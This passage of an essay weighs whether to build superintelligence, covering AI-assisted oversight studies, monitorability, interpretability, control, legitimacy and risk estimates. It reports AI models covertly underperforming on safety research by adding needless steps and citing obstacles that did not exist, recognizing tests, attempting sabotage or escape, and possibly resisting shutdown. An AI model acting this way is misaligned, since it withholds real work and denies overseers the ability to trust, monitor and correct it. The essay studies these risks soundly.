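The frontier labs hope to get around this by having AI do the checking. In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, wrote that humans "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts that they planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. Leike, now at Anthropic, still thinks that aligning a superintelligence directly would be much harder than building a model that is as good as people at this research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. Somebody would still have to judge that model's research, though.

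Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well people and models can do this. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the three proposals independently, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then counted how often one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair. Random choices would match about half the time.

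| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not improve agreement overall. Only the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after talking did clearly better than chance, and these were less than a fifth of the total. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

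To test AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They allowed pairs from different questions and limited how often any one proposal could appear. For the 92 remaining pairs, they estimate that a second researcher would agree with the first researcher 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the others scored too close to 50% to rule out guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were in this latter group, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents' abilities.

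The 77% overstates how good people are at this job, because it leaves out the proposals they found hard to rank. It also measures agreement, and researchers who agree can all be wrong. On the other hand, a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, too little for a considered opinion, and that the models had few resources too. The study's timetable supports the ten-minute figure. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, so more time might help both the researchers and the models.

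Still, these were specialists reading ordinary proposals in plain English. If experts often cannot agree which of two such proposals is better, they are poorly placed to judge a superintelligence's plan for keeping its successor safe.

Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that many recent evaluations found AI agents making progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify. Agents have done worse on open-ended work. In the study the article describes, researchers gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. Automated reviews that the agents had commissioned identified many of the same faults, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings. The study covered only two cases,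 and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

If this pattern continues, AI will become superhuman at work people can check before it becomes reliable at work they can't. That would complicate the labs' plan, because researchers can usually score attempts to make a system more capable but often can't score judgments about whether it is safe.

### Watching the machine and looking inside it

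People might not need to judge a machine's plans if they could catch it misbehaving. Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions, and often the reasoning text it writes along the way. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, argues in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this oversight matters more because nobody has solved alignment.

The institute's evidence is discouraging. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI agent monitorable to the extent that somebody can catch it when it does something undesirable. The researchers tracked the properties that make this possible in frontier models before release and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. One such property is how much a model has to write down to think, since a monitor that reads a model's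 notes cannot catch a plan that never appears in them. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts, based on OpenAI's safety report, that monitors with access to both a model's actions and its written reasoning can for now still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. But the trend is against models becoming easier to check as they improve.

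Interpretability research tries to understand a network by examining its internals. Its simplest tool is a linear probe. To build one for cats, a researcher has a model process many texts about cats, records how strongly each artificial neuron responds, and averages the results. The average gives a direction in the network's internal space that represents cats. Later activity along that direction suggests that cats have come up again.

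Researchers once hoped for much more, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts. They looked for single neurons that each stood for one concept and found none. In 2023 they discovered that combinations of neurons could stand for concepts, so a network with tens of thousands of neurons could represent millions of concepts. They trained smaller AIs to map the combinations, and in a toy network of 512 neurons they found a combination that seemed to mean "God". The method then did badly on real language models. Different teams mapping the same model got different results, and a combination that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection. Lie detectors built from the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

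Two of the leading interpretability teams have since changed their priorities. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted toward work that could help with safety now or within about 18 months, such as detecting and investigating misbehavior that a model does not put into words. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers may have to look inside the model to find out what happened.

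Researchers can already see some of what happens inside a model. Anthropic's "Jacobian lens" reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. A Jacobian is a table showing how much a small change in each input to a calculation would change each output. The lens averages many such tables, taken at different points in many texts, into a single translation from internal activity to words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the internal activity into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor translations. This version more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present the result as preliminary.

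This is progress on opacity, but a list of concepts falls far short of explaining why a model chose one plan over another. If an idea has no human word, a lens that translates into human words would presumably give the closest one. Testing a deception detector is also difficult, because researchers need cases in which they already know whether a model was deceiving them. Baig and colleagues give this as an example of safety work without a clear right answer, since it requires deciding what a model believes and intends.

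Full understanding may be unnecessary. A smoke alarm is useful to people who know nothing about combustion, and a crude signal that a model is hiding something could be useful in the same way. But manufacturers can test smoke alarms repeatedly with small fires, and nobody can safely run equivalent tests on a superintelligence.

### Trust without understanding

One reply to the third premise is that people already trust what they cannot check. Few patients could assess a surgeon's technique, and hardly anyone reads the code that runs a bank. But people have reasons for this trust. Surgeons have track records and mostly want what their patients want, injured patients can sue, and rival experts check one another's work. The reply succeeds only if people would have similar reasons to trust a superintelligence.

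A track record is the easiest of these to imagine. If a machine behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, a statistician can be 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 cases of the same kind. A machine that misbehaved at that rate would have only about a 5% chance (0.997 multiplied by itself 1,000 times) of passing every trial. A failure rate just under 3 in 1,000 would be poor for a machine that could cause a catastrophe, though excellent for a spelling checker. The trials also have to resemble the situation that matters. No trial can show how a machine would behave once people can no longer stop it, because trials take place while people still can.

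The evidence is weaker still if machines can recognize tests, because they may behave differently outside them. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor. A surgeon might also operate more carefully in front of an examiner, but few people suspect surgeons of having entirely different aims when unobserved.

That confidence comes mainly from shared motives. Surgeons are human, so patients can guess fairly well what tempts them and what would shame them. Researchers have much less basis for guessing a model's motives. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account of a model that added unnecessary steps to safety work, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist. In OpenAI's tests with otherwise matched coding tasks, the model met about 10% of the hidden marking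 criteria when the task appeared to be safety research and about 16% when it appeared to be research on making models more capable.

The model's written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behavior as misalignment. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, saw no evidence that the model was strategically underperforming and thought it more likely that it treated the tasks as suspect without openly refusing them. He may be right, since telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. But people with full access to the model still had to guess at its motive.

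Liability gives surgeons and companies a reason to take care even when their motives are poor. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, a chapter on whether the law should treat AI systems as persons, points out that a company's decisions can ultimately be traced to people, while an AI's actions may be opaque even to its creators. Ordering an AI to pay damages would achieve nothing if it owned nothing. Chesterman would keep people liable, give them strict duties of oversight, and require them to set money aside for possible harms. This approach would suit self-driving cars, but it would do much less about a disaster that cost more than the builder could pay or left no working courts.

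Rival experts seem the best hope, because other machines could be the rivals. Two superintelligences from different companies might expose each other's errors, and people could follow an argument between them more easily than produce it themselves. The machines would need different blind spots and no interest in cooperating against their audience. Somebody would also have to decide between them when they disagreed, which may be difficult. TASTE reports that the researchers in its study often disagreed even after discussing the proposals with a colleague.

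Rost explains why losing one of these supports would probably mean losing several. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but its head still has to answer legislators' questions, and politicians can appoint somebody else. The other checks still work when one is weak. But all of them rely on overseers who can judge the bank's performance for themselves, as legislators with economists on their staff can. If no overseer can judge a superintelligence's performance, its explanations, its answers to questions, and the threat of replacing it all become much less effective.

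The third premise also concerns correction, which does not always require understanding. People can unplug a computer without knowing how it works, but they have to know when to do it, and the machine has to let them. Rost finds three ways that people might keep the ability to correct a machine much more capable than they are. The machine might sincerely accept correction, which amounts to solving alignment. Its design might make resistance impossible whatever its abilities, which nobody has shown how to do. Or it might be too weak to resist, but then it would not be much more capable than people. Rost adds that the machine might come to accept correction through its own reasoning, because keeping people's trust serves its work, but leaves open whether this differs from the first way.

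None of this means that people should refuse to use any AI they cannot check. If a translation program makes a mistake, its users can usually notice the damage, limit it, and switch to another program. The third premise is most convincing where mistakes would be hidden, very large, or permanent. The more power a machine has, the more of its mistakes will be like that.

### Giving power and letting it be taken

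The fourth premise is a moral claim that few people would reject for a human ruler. Some might still accept unchecked power in an emergency. The Roman Senate, for example, could appoint a dictator with full authority for up to six months, and in 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in 16 days and resigned at once. Rost argues that this arrangement worked because the dictator was only somewhat more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered for refusing. A superintelligence might face none of these constraints, and nobody could rely on a time limit that it was able to ignore.

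Most people who want to build such machines would dispute the fifth premise instead. They could keep the machine in a secure computer system, or use it only as an adviser. But in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, argues that a smart misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing, so holding back its release would not prevent that harm. Another evaluator favors earlier testing and tighter confinement, but doubts that people can easily build a secure box around something much smarter than they are.

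An adviser can also gain power without escaping. Rost describes how a machine with a narrow official role might come to govern a great deal, even without being hostile. Legislatures might see it do well and give it more tasks, each by a proper vote. In a crisis, it might exceed its mandate effectively and receive approval afterward. And since most policies affect one another, nobody could set firm limits on its responsibilities. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, reports that many people who oppose handing the future over to AI also expect strong pressure to do so once a superintelligence exists, because the known alternatives all look worse in some way.

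The fifth premise is only that there is a risk of unspecified size, which is hard to deny. Someone who thinks the labs will probably learn to check their machines in time, or that a superintelligence would probably be benevolent anyway, can accept all five premises and still want to build one.

### An authority that nobody can follow

Even a benevolent superintelligence that made no mistakes would not satisfy everyone. A long tradition in political philosophy holds that people who exercise power over others owe them reasons. John Rawls argued that political power is legitimate only when exercised under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that officials must justify it by "public reason", meaning reasons accessible to every citizen. Citizens could not judge whether a machine's reasons were acceptable if none of them could follow those reasons. David Estlund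 adds that knowing better does not give someone authority over others. For example, a doctor may know what a neighbor should eat, but that does not give the doctor the right to control the neighbor's diet.

Ordinary secrecy can cause a milder version of the problem. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. Defendants could not see how it worked because its developer claimed a trade secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and barred judges from letting it determine a sentence. Rost points out that COMPAS is a simple statistical model that people could understand if the company disclosed it. A diligent reader can also get through a difficult 200-page judicial opinion and object to it, but disclosure would not help in the same way with reasoning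 that nobody could follow.

Most citizens can't follow a central bank's economics, yet few call the bank a tyranny. They don't have to follow it themselves, because independent economists can, and some of them will complain loudly if the bank's reasons are bad. No one could check an incomprehensible machine's reasons in this way.

The philosopher Joseph Raz offers the best argument for accepting the authority of a machine that people don't understand. On his account, an authority is legitimate if people who follow its directions do better at what they already have reason to do. A hiker who wants to get home can accept a guide's authority without knowing how the guide reads the weather, as long as the hiker can independently judge how the guide's earlier trips turned out. Rost doubts that people could independently judge the results of a superintelligence that ran much of society. Its decisions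 would change so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it, and it could foresee and influence the statistics people used to assess it. It might even be the only one able to tell whether those statistics still measured anything people cared about.

Philip Pettit thinks that people are unfree whenever somebody has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. On this view, good results would not make people free under a superintelligent machine that they could not control. Pettit would give citizens effective control over those who govern them, for example by letting them challenge decisions and replace officials. It is unclear what such control would mean over a machine that could outthink any challenge. Rost concludes that better institutions would not solve this problem or the problem of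 public reason, and that both need new political theory.

Rost's standards come from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can understand and contest what their rulers do, so a ruler that is incomprehensible by definition was bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the same standards. This shows that the standards can distinguish between human institutions, but any incomprehensible ruler might still fail them automatically. Rost also replies, more persuasively, that the failure reveals an assumption political theorists never had to state, because every ruler so far has been human. Someone who cares only about results can reject the assumption, but then has to explain how people would know that the results were good.

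The argument from legitimacy is narrower than the argument from safety because it applies only to machines with authority over people, and not to one that only proves theorems. Citizens could also decide, for reasons they fully understood, to let a machine settle certain matters, although whether they can consent to what they cannot understand is a further question. Rost suggests limiting any such machine to areas where people can judge it by outcomes. A machine that forecast floods might qualify, because people can compare its forecasts with the floods that occur. If it also decided which towns to protect, people in the unprotected towns would want to know the reasons for its decisions.

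## What would make this one of the most consequential choices humanity faces

How much the risk should count against building a superintelligence depends on how likely a disaster is and how much people would lose in one. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) reports that many people who work on AI safety expect AI to automate AI research within a few years, then quickly surpass the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task, and transform the world soon afterward. If this is true, he writes, it is perhaps the most important truth in human history. But a choice can be important in some ways and not in others.

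### The parts of consequence

A choice is more consequential the more people it affects, the more it changes each of their lives, the longer its effects last, the harder they are to undo, and the more the outcome depends on the choice. Moving the clocks forward affects a whole country, but only slightly and for a few months, while amputating a leg changes one person's life greatly and permanently. The outcome has to depend on the choice because some enormous changes, such as the sun eventually making the Earth uninhabitable, will happen whatever anyone decides this year.

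| | Superintelligence | Nuclear weapons | Climate change | Farming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | Everyone | Billions, in a large war | Everyone, unequally | Nearly everyone since |
| Change to each life | Anything from great benefit to death | Death, injury or famine | Slight for some, fatal for others | New diet, work, homes and family size |
| Duration | Possibly permanent | Decades or longer | Centuries to millennia | About 12,000 years so far |
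| Can people undo it? | Perhaps not | They can disarm, but not undo a war | Slowly and in part | Not without mass starvation |
| Does the outcome depend on choice? | Greatly, if all the builders can stop | Greatly | Yes, through very many choices | Hardly at all, for any one group |

Building a superintelligence could be the last decision about it that people control, because it might then make its own decisions. Nuclear weapons come closest in how many people a single decision could kill, but people still decide what to do with them after they are built. No government has used one in war since August 1945, and South Africa dismantled its own. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, expect that nobody could switch off a superintelligence, because it would run in many copies and would have prepared for the attempt. Nobody can test that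 prediction safely, so it is a reason for caution more than an established fact.

How consequential the choice is depends partly on who makes it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, point out that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, which is hard to get, and that rival countries can match the best models within months. If so, one country's refusal to build superintelligence might change little, while a refusal by every country able to build it would change a great deal.

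Climate change affects everyone and will last a very long time, but the damage grows gradually, and people who have emitted too much for 20 years can still emit less in the next 20. Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop today's neural networks, told New Humanist that people had decades to respond to climate change and may not have as long with AI.

Farming may be the most consequential thing people have ever done, but nobody decided on it for humanity. People in several parts of the world took it up independently over thousands of years. Each family that planted a field had its own reasons, and a band that refused would have changed little, because its farming neighbors would soon have outnumbered it. Eventually there were far too many people to feed by hunting and gathering. Superintelligence could come about in the same way if competition leaves its builders little choice.

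### What a 10% risk amounts to

About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so each percentage point of risk that building a superintelligence would kill everyone adds 82 million expected deaths. If the risk were 10%, the expected number of deaths would be 820 million, more than 13 times the number of people who now die each year from all causes.

In this example, either everyone dies or nobody does, and 820 million would be the average death toll if humanity could take the same gamble many times. Humanity can't repeat the gamble, so some people doubt that the average is the right guide. The average may even understate what is at stake, because extinction would leave no survivors, while 820 million certain deaths would leave more than seven billion people to mourn the dead and carry on.

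The example also assumes that the risk would be zero if nobody built the machine. To compare two options, we need the difference between their risks. Suppose building now carries a 10% risk and building after ten years of safety research carries a 6% risk. Waiting would then save 328 million lives in expectation, before subtracting any lives lost because of the delay. If the research lowered the risk only from 10% to 9.9%, the choice would matter much less, even though just as many lives would be at stake.

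### Counting people who do not exist yet

The 820 million leaves out future generations. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people they might include. He assumed that about 10 billion people could live around an average star. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars, so it could support 10^23 people at a time. If each lived for a century, every second of delay in settling those stars would mean losing more than 10^13 (ten trillion) potential lives. He also made an estimate for minds that run on computers. He divided the computing power he thought a star could supply (10^42 operations per second) by that of a human brain (10^17), which gives 10^25 minds per star, or 10^38 for the whole supercluster. He put the loss at 10^38 lives per century of delay, or about 10^29 per second.

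Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though they seem to be a reason to rush. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could speed up or delay the settlement of space by only years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

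The argument holds even if people never settle other galaxies. If people stayed on Earth and kept having about 130 million babies a year for another million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species lasts, 130 trillion more people would be born. A 10% risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of 13 trillion of those lives, nearly 16,000 times the expected loss among people alive today.

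Many people do not count the lives of people who would never be born as part of the loss from extinction. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist are not missing anything. Bostrom reasoned that, on this view, extinction would take perhaps 40 years from each living person, which he thought comparable to the harm done by poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would then be very important but would not take priority over everything else. Someone with this view might also want technology to advance quickly, in case it could greatly extend the lives of people already alive.

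Both positions have implications that are hard to accept. Large decisions change who meets whom, and so which people are born. If our generation ruined the climate, most people alive in 2200 would not have existed without the damage. As long as their lives were worth living, it would be hard to say, on a strict person-affecting view, whom we had wronged. Counting every possible life equally implies that a couple who decide against having a happy child have passed up something about as good as saving a life, which few couples believe.

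Bostrom's larger number is also hard to use as an argument against building superintelligence, because it includes minds that run on computers. If machines replaced people and had lives worth living, much of the value he was counting might survive. De Garis's Cosmists would welcome that result. People who think it would still be a catastrophe must care about something other than the number of good lives, such as the people who would die or the things humans have made and want to pass on.

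### Where the estimates of the risk come from

The 10% in the example is close to several published estimates. The best-known survey is by AI Impacts, a research project that surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023. Its *FAQ* explains that it asked each researcher about outcomes similar to extinction in two ways, using four differently worded questions in all. The median answer was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the fourth. New Humanist collected estimates from prominent individuals, and Common Dreams gives a more recent range for Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks.

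| Who | Estimated chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed AI researchers (median) | 5%, or 10% on one question | Extinction or something like it |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI wiping out humanity |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | AI going catastrophically wrong for civilization |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | Well below 1% | AI wiping out humanity |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Near certainty | Everyone dying, if anyone builds superintelligence |

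These are not all estimates of the same risk. Amodei's includes disasters that some people would survive, and Yudkowsky's applies only if somebody builds a superintelligent machine. In an earlier estimate of 10% within 30 years, Hinton assumed that governments would not regulate AI strongly.

These forecasts of human extinction are also weak evidence. We can't check them as we would a weather forecaster's, by seeing whether it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to estimate a rate. Even thousands of researchers' estimates are not independent, since the researchers read the same papers and talk to one another. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reports that the people who ran the survey warned against treating experts' predictions as a reliable guide to the truth,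 yet its headline presents a median guess as a scientific finding.

A median can also hide a lot of disagreement. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 50%, their median is 5% but their mean is about 14%. Someone who trusted all five equally would have to calculate expected deaths from the mean, which gives nearly 1.2 billion instead of the median's 410 million.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, went further in a 2024 essay called *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They are right that nobody should choose between two policies because one expert says 8% and another says 12%. But a government that ignores all the estimates is still acting as if the risk were low, and it has no better evidence for that. The estimates at least show that many well-informed people, including some who are building the technology,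 do not consider the risk negligible.

### Impossible, distant or confused

The choice is only this consequential if superintelligence is possible. Brains are physical objects, so human-level intelligence is clearly possible, but it doesn't follow that anything could go far beyond it. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, quotes Bengio's suggestion that AI might hit a "wall" because problems become exponentially more complex. If so, computers might become as smart as humans and have faster access to knowledge, but go no further. Bengio also noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people without being superintelligent. He has since become one of the most prominent scientists warning about superintelligence. The wall could still exist, but nobody has shown that it is near the human level, and machines have already gone far past that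 level in chess.

A more common objection is that superintelligence is too far off to worry about. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago skeptics told people to wake them when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, or when AI solved one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. In September he wrote that these things had happened, and he scorned people who kept choosing new signs to wait for. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the Clay list, came two months later. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

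There are also serious arguments that AI will advance more slowly, which the November 2026 blog post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes. The writer Ramez Naam argues that AI can automate only short stretches of AI research and that each further advance will need much more computing power and money. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that new ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. *Iron Makes Iron* recounts evidence for a faster pace. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. Skeptics replied that Anthropic had removed much of the data from the public report, and that its spending on computing was growing even faster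 than its models' abilities.

This dispute is mostly about how long people have to decide. A later arrival is a good reason to be less alarmed, because people would have more time to study the machine and change their minds, and could reasonably spend more of today's effort on other problems. It doesn't make the choice less consequential, because a superintelligence built in 2080 could kill as many people as one built in 2028 and be just as hard to undo.

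Some critics think the idea of superintelligence is confused. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage also quotes, calls "intelligence" just a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it. He concludes that one project could not suddenly leave the rest of the world behind. This is a good reply to people such as Hunt and Yampolskiy, who write about machines a thousand or a billion times smarter than humans, since nobody has explained what the units are. But even if intelligence is not a single quantity, a machine would be dangerous if it outdid people at the activities that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion, weapons design and long-term planning.

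### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies. They warn that drastic policies designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

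Their prediction about speed depends on what has to happen after researchers improve a model. Companies have to turn it into products, early users have to learn what the products are good for, and organizations then have to rearrange their work. In his July lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) used factories as an example. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. It took them 40 years to work out that electricity let them put power wherever they wanted it, and to reorganize the whole building around an assembly line. Narayanan also reported that over about two years the accuracy of leading AI models had risen dramatically, while their reliability had improved by only 5 or 10 percentage points. A company can't give an important job to a system that fails unpredictably, even if its best work is impressive.

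Narayanan said the framework applies "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He does not think self-improvement would lead automatically to superintelligence, because some obstacles are outside the laboratory. A new medicine may need clinical trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, and no computer can predict the weather precisely a year ahead. He also thinks people are limited more by their learning and tools than by their biology, so better AI could make them more capable too.

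The evidence from 2026 for this view is mixed. In July Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great creative leaps of human science, though he offered his explanations only as hypotheses. Four months later Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which makes that judgment look out of date, at least for mathematics. But he had also said that AI is much better at tasks where success is easy to verify, and few things are easier to verify than a proof in Lean. METR's finding was also about well-specified tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the study whose two AI-written papers the original researchers rejected, the agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions. None of these results is much evidence of how fast hospitals or governments will reorganize, which is the slowest step in his account.

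The slow spread of AI through the economy is less reassuring about disasters. The journalist Derek Thompson made this criticism after asking in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI was a normal technology. As Kapoor and Narayanan describe his position, he accepts their account of jobs but thinks AI's dangers are abnormal, because new abilities can surprise even the developers. They reply that they never relied on slow adoption to prevent misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to change. They would instead strengthen society's defenses.

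The same must be true of a machine that acts against its owners' wishes, which could break into a hospital's computers without waiting for the hospital to redesign its wards. Narayanan answers that people should never let AI run companies or hire and fire workers, because that would be a disaster for democracy and human dignity even if the AI were aligned. He told Persuasion that threats to humanity's existence were a valid worry. So the "normal technology" view gives good reasons to expect slower economic change than the labs predict, and to count the harm a mistaken ban could do. It does not show that the choice is unimportant, since its proponents think the future depends heavily on what people allow AI to do.

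### Tiny chances of vast stakes

Bostrom wrote that even the slightest effect on the probability of settling space outweighs any effect on when it happens. Suppose the future could contain 10^30 people, as his lower estimate implies over a billion years. An action that raised the chance of that future by one in a billion billion would then be worth a trillion lives in expectation. That is over 100 times the number of people now alive, so by this reasoning the action would be better than saving all of them for certain.

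Most people think this reasoning goes wrong somewhere, and philosophers call the willingness to follow it fanaticism. Nobody can tell whether an action raises a probability by one in a billion billion or lowers it by the same amount, and anyone could use such reasoning to justify almost any demand by inventing a large enough reward. Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain threshold, but any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and many small risks can add up to a large one.

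The objection is strong against arguments that depend on both a tiny probability and an enormous future, but the argument about living people depends on neither. A household with a 1% chance of a fire in a given year buys insurance, and nobody calls this fanatical. A 1% chance that superintelligence kills everyone would still mean an expected loss of 82 million people. If LeCun is right that the risk is lower than that of an asteroid strike, the case is much weaker, though NASA took the asteroid risk seriously enough to crash a spacecraft into an asteroid in 2022 as a test of changing its path.

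The objection also casts more doubt on the importance of one person's choice than on the importance of humanity's. An engineer who quits a lab may have almost no effect on whether the world builds superintelligence, but an agreement among all the countries able to build it could have a very large effect.

### Whether talk of the stakes serves the companies

When a company says its product is powerful enough to end civilization, it is also telling investors that the product is very powerful. *Iron Makes Iron* notes that Anthropic disclosed, in the filing for its planned public share sale, that AI might soon dramatically speed up its progress. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes critics who say that speculation about the future distracts people from harms AI already causes, including discrimination and threats to privacy and labor rights.

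These are good reasons to discount what the companies say about their own products, but weaker reasons to dismiss the danger, because commercial interests can also lead people to play it down. New Humanist points out that Peter Thiel, who has warned that fear could lead to too much regulation of AI, invests in AI companies. Bengio and Hinton, who are among the most worried, are not selling a model. Attention to extinction can crowd out attention to discrimination, but a government can address both, and some measures, such as independent testing, would help with each.

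New Humanist also warns that frightened democracies may suspend freedoms and adopt emergency powers that outlast the emergency. And people who believe everything is at stake may conclude that they should be in charge. In 2016 Elon Musk accused Google DeepMind of wanting "one mind to rule the world". He now says people can trust his own company, xAI, to build superintelligence.

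## Reasons given for building

Some people who warn that AI could end in catastrophe are also building it, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic. People who want to go ahead usually argue that superintelligence would bring benefits, that rivals would build it anyway, that nobody can stop it, or that the machines themselves would have value. These arguments support different conclusions. Someone might show that humanity should build a superintelligence eventually without showing that it should do so soon. Someone who wishes that nobody would ever build one can still think that, if somebody is going to, it would be better for one company to do it than another.

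### Cures and prosperity

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls moving from biology to AI in 2014 because he expected it to become the best way to speed up medical research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published two months before Part 2, he predicted that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

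A superintelligence might find new cures sooner. People who will die without those cures matter as much as the people a machine might kill, and a cure that comes ten years late won't save them. Faster growth could lift many others out of poverty. A superintelligence might also protect people against pandemics, wars or badly made machines.

These benefits justify building a superintelligence, though, only if they depend on having one. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that they mostly don't. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He would keep people from building systems that combine high autonomy, wide generality and intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. Tool AI, as he calls it, lacks at least one of these properties. For example, a program that plays Go better than anyone is highly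 intelligent but narrow, and a general assistant that only answers questions is not autonomous.

Aguirre's best evidence is that narrow systems have already done a lot for science. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation, which companies have since greatly improved on, could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable economic growth even if nobody trained a bigger one.

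He then goes through what enthusiasts hope to get from superintelligence. Cures, longer lives and clean energy would be almost entirely good, but scientists with better tools could pursue them too. Redesigned humans, molecular factories and minds copied onto computers would be about as hard to manage as AI itself. Superhuman advice and planning would in practice mean machines telling people what to do. If this is right, people have most reason to be nervous about the benefits that most clearly need a superintelligence.

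Aguirre admits that curing every disease would take longer under his approach and writes, "This is a real cost." He thinks the delay is worth it because rushing could lose everything, while people who wait can still build the machine later and almost everyone will share in the rewards. Those who die in the meantime will not, and their number depends on how much sooner a superintelligence would help them.

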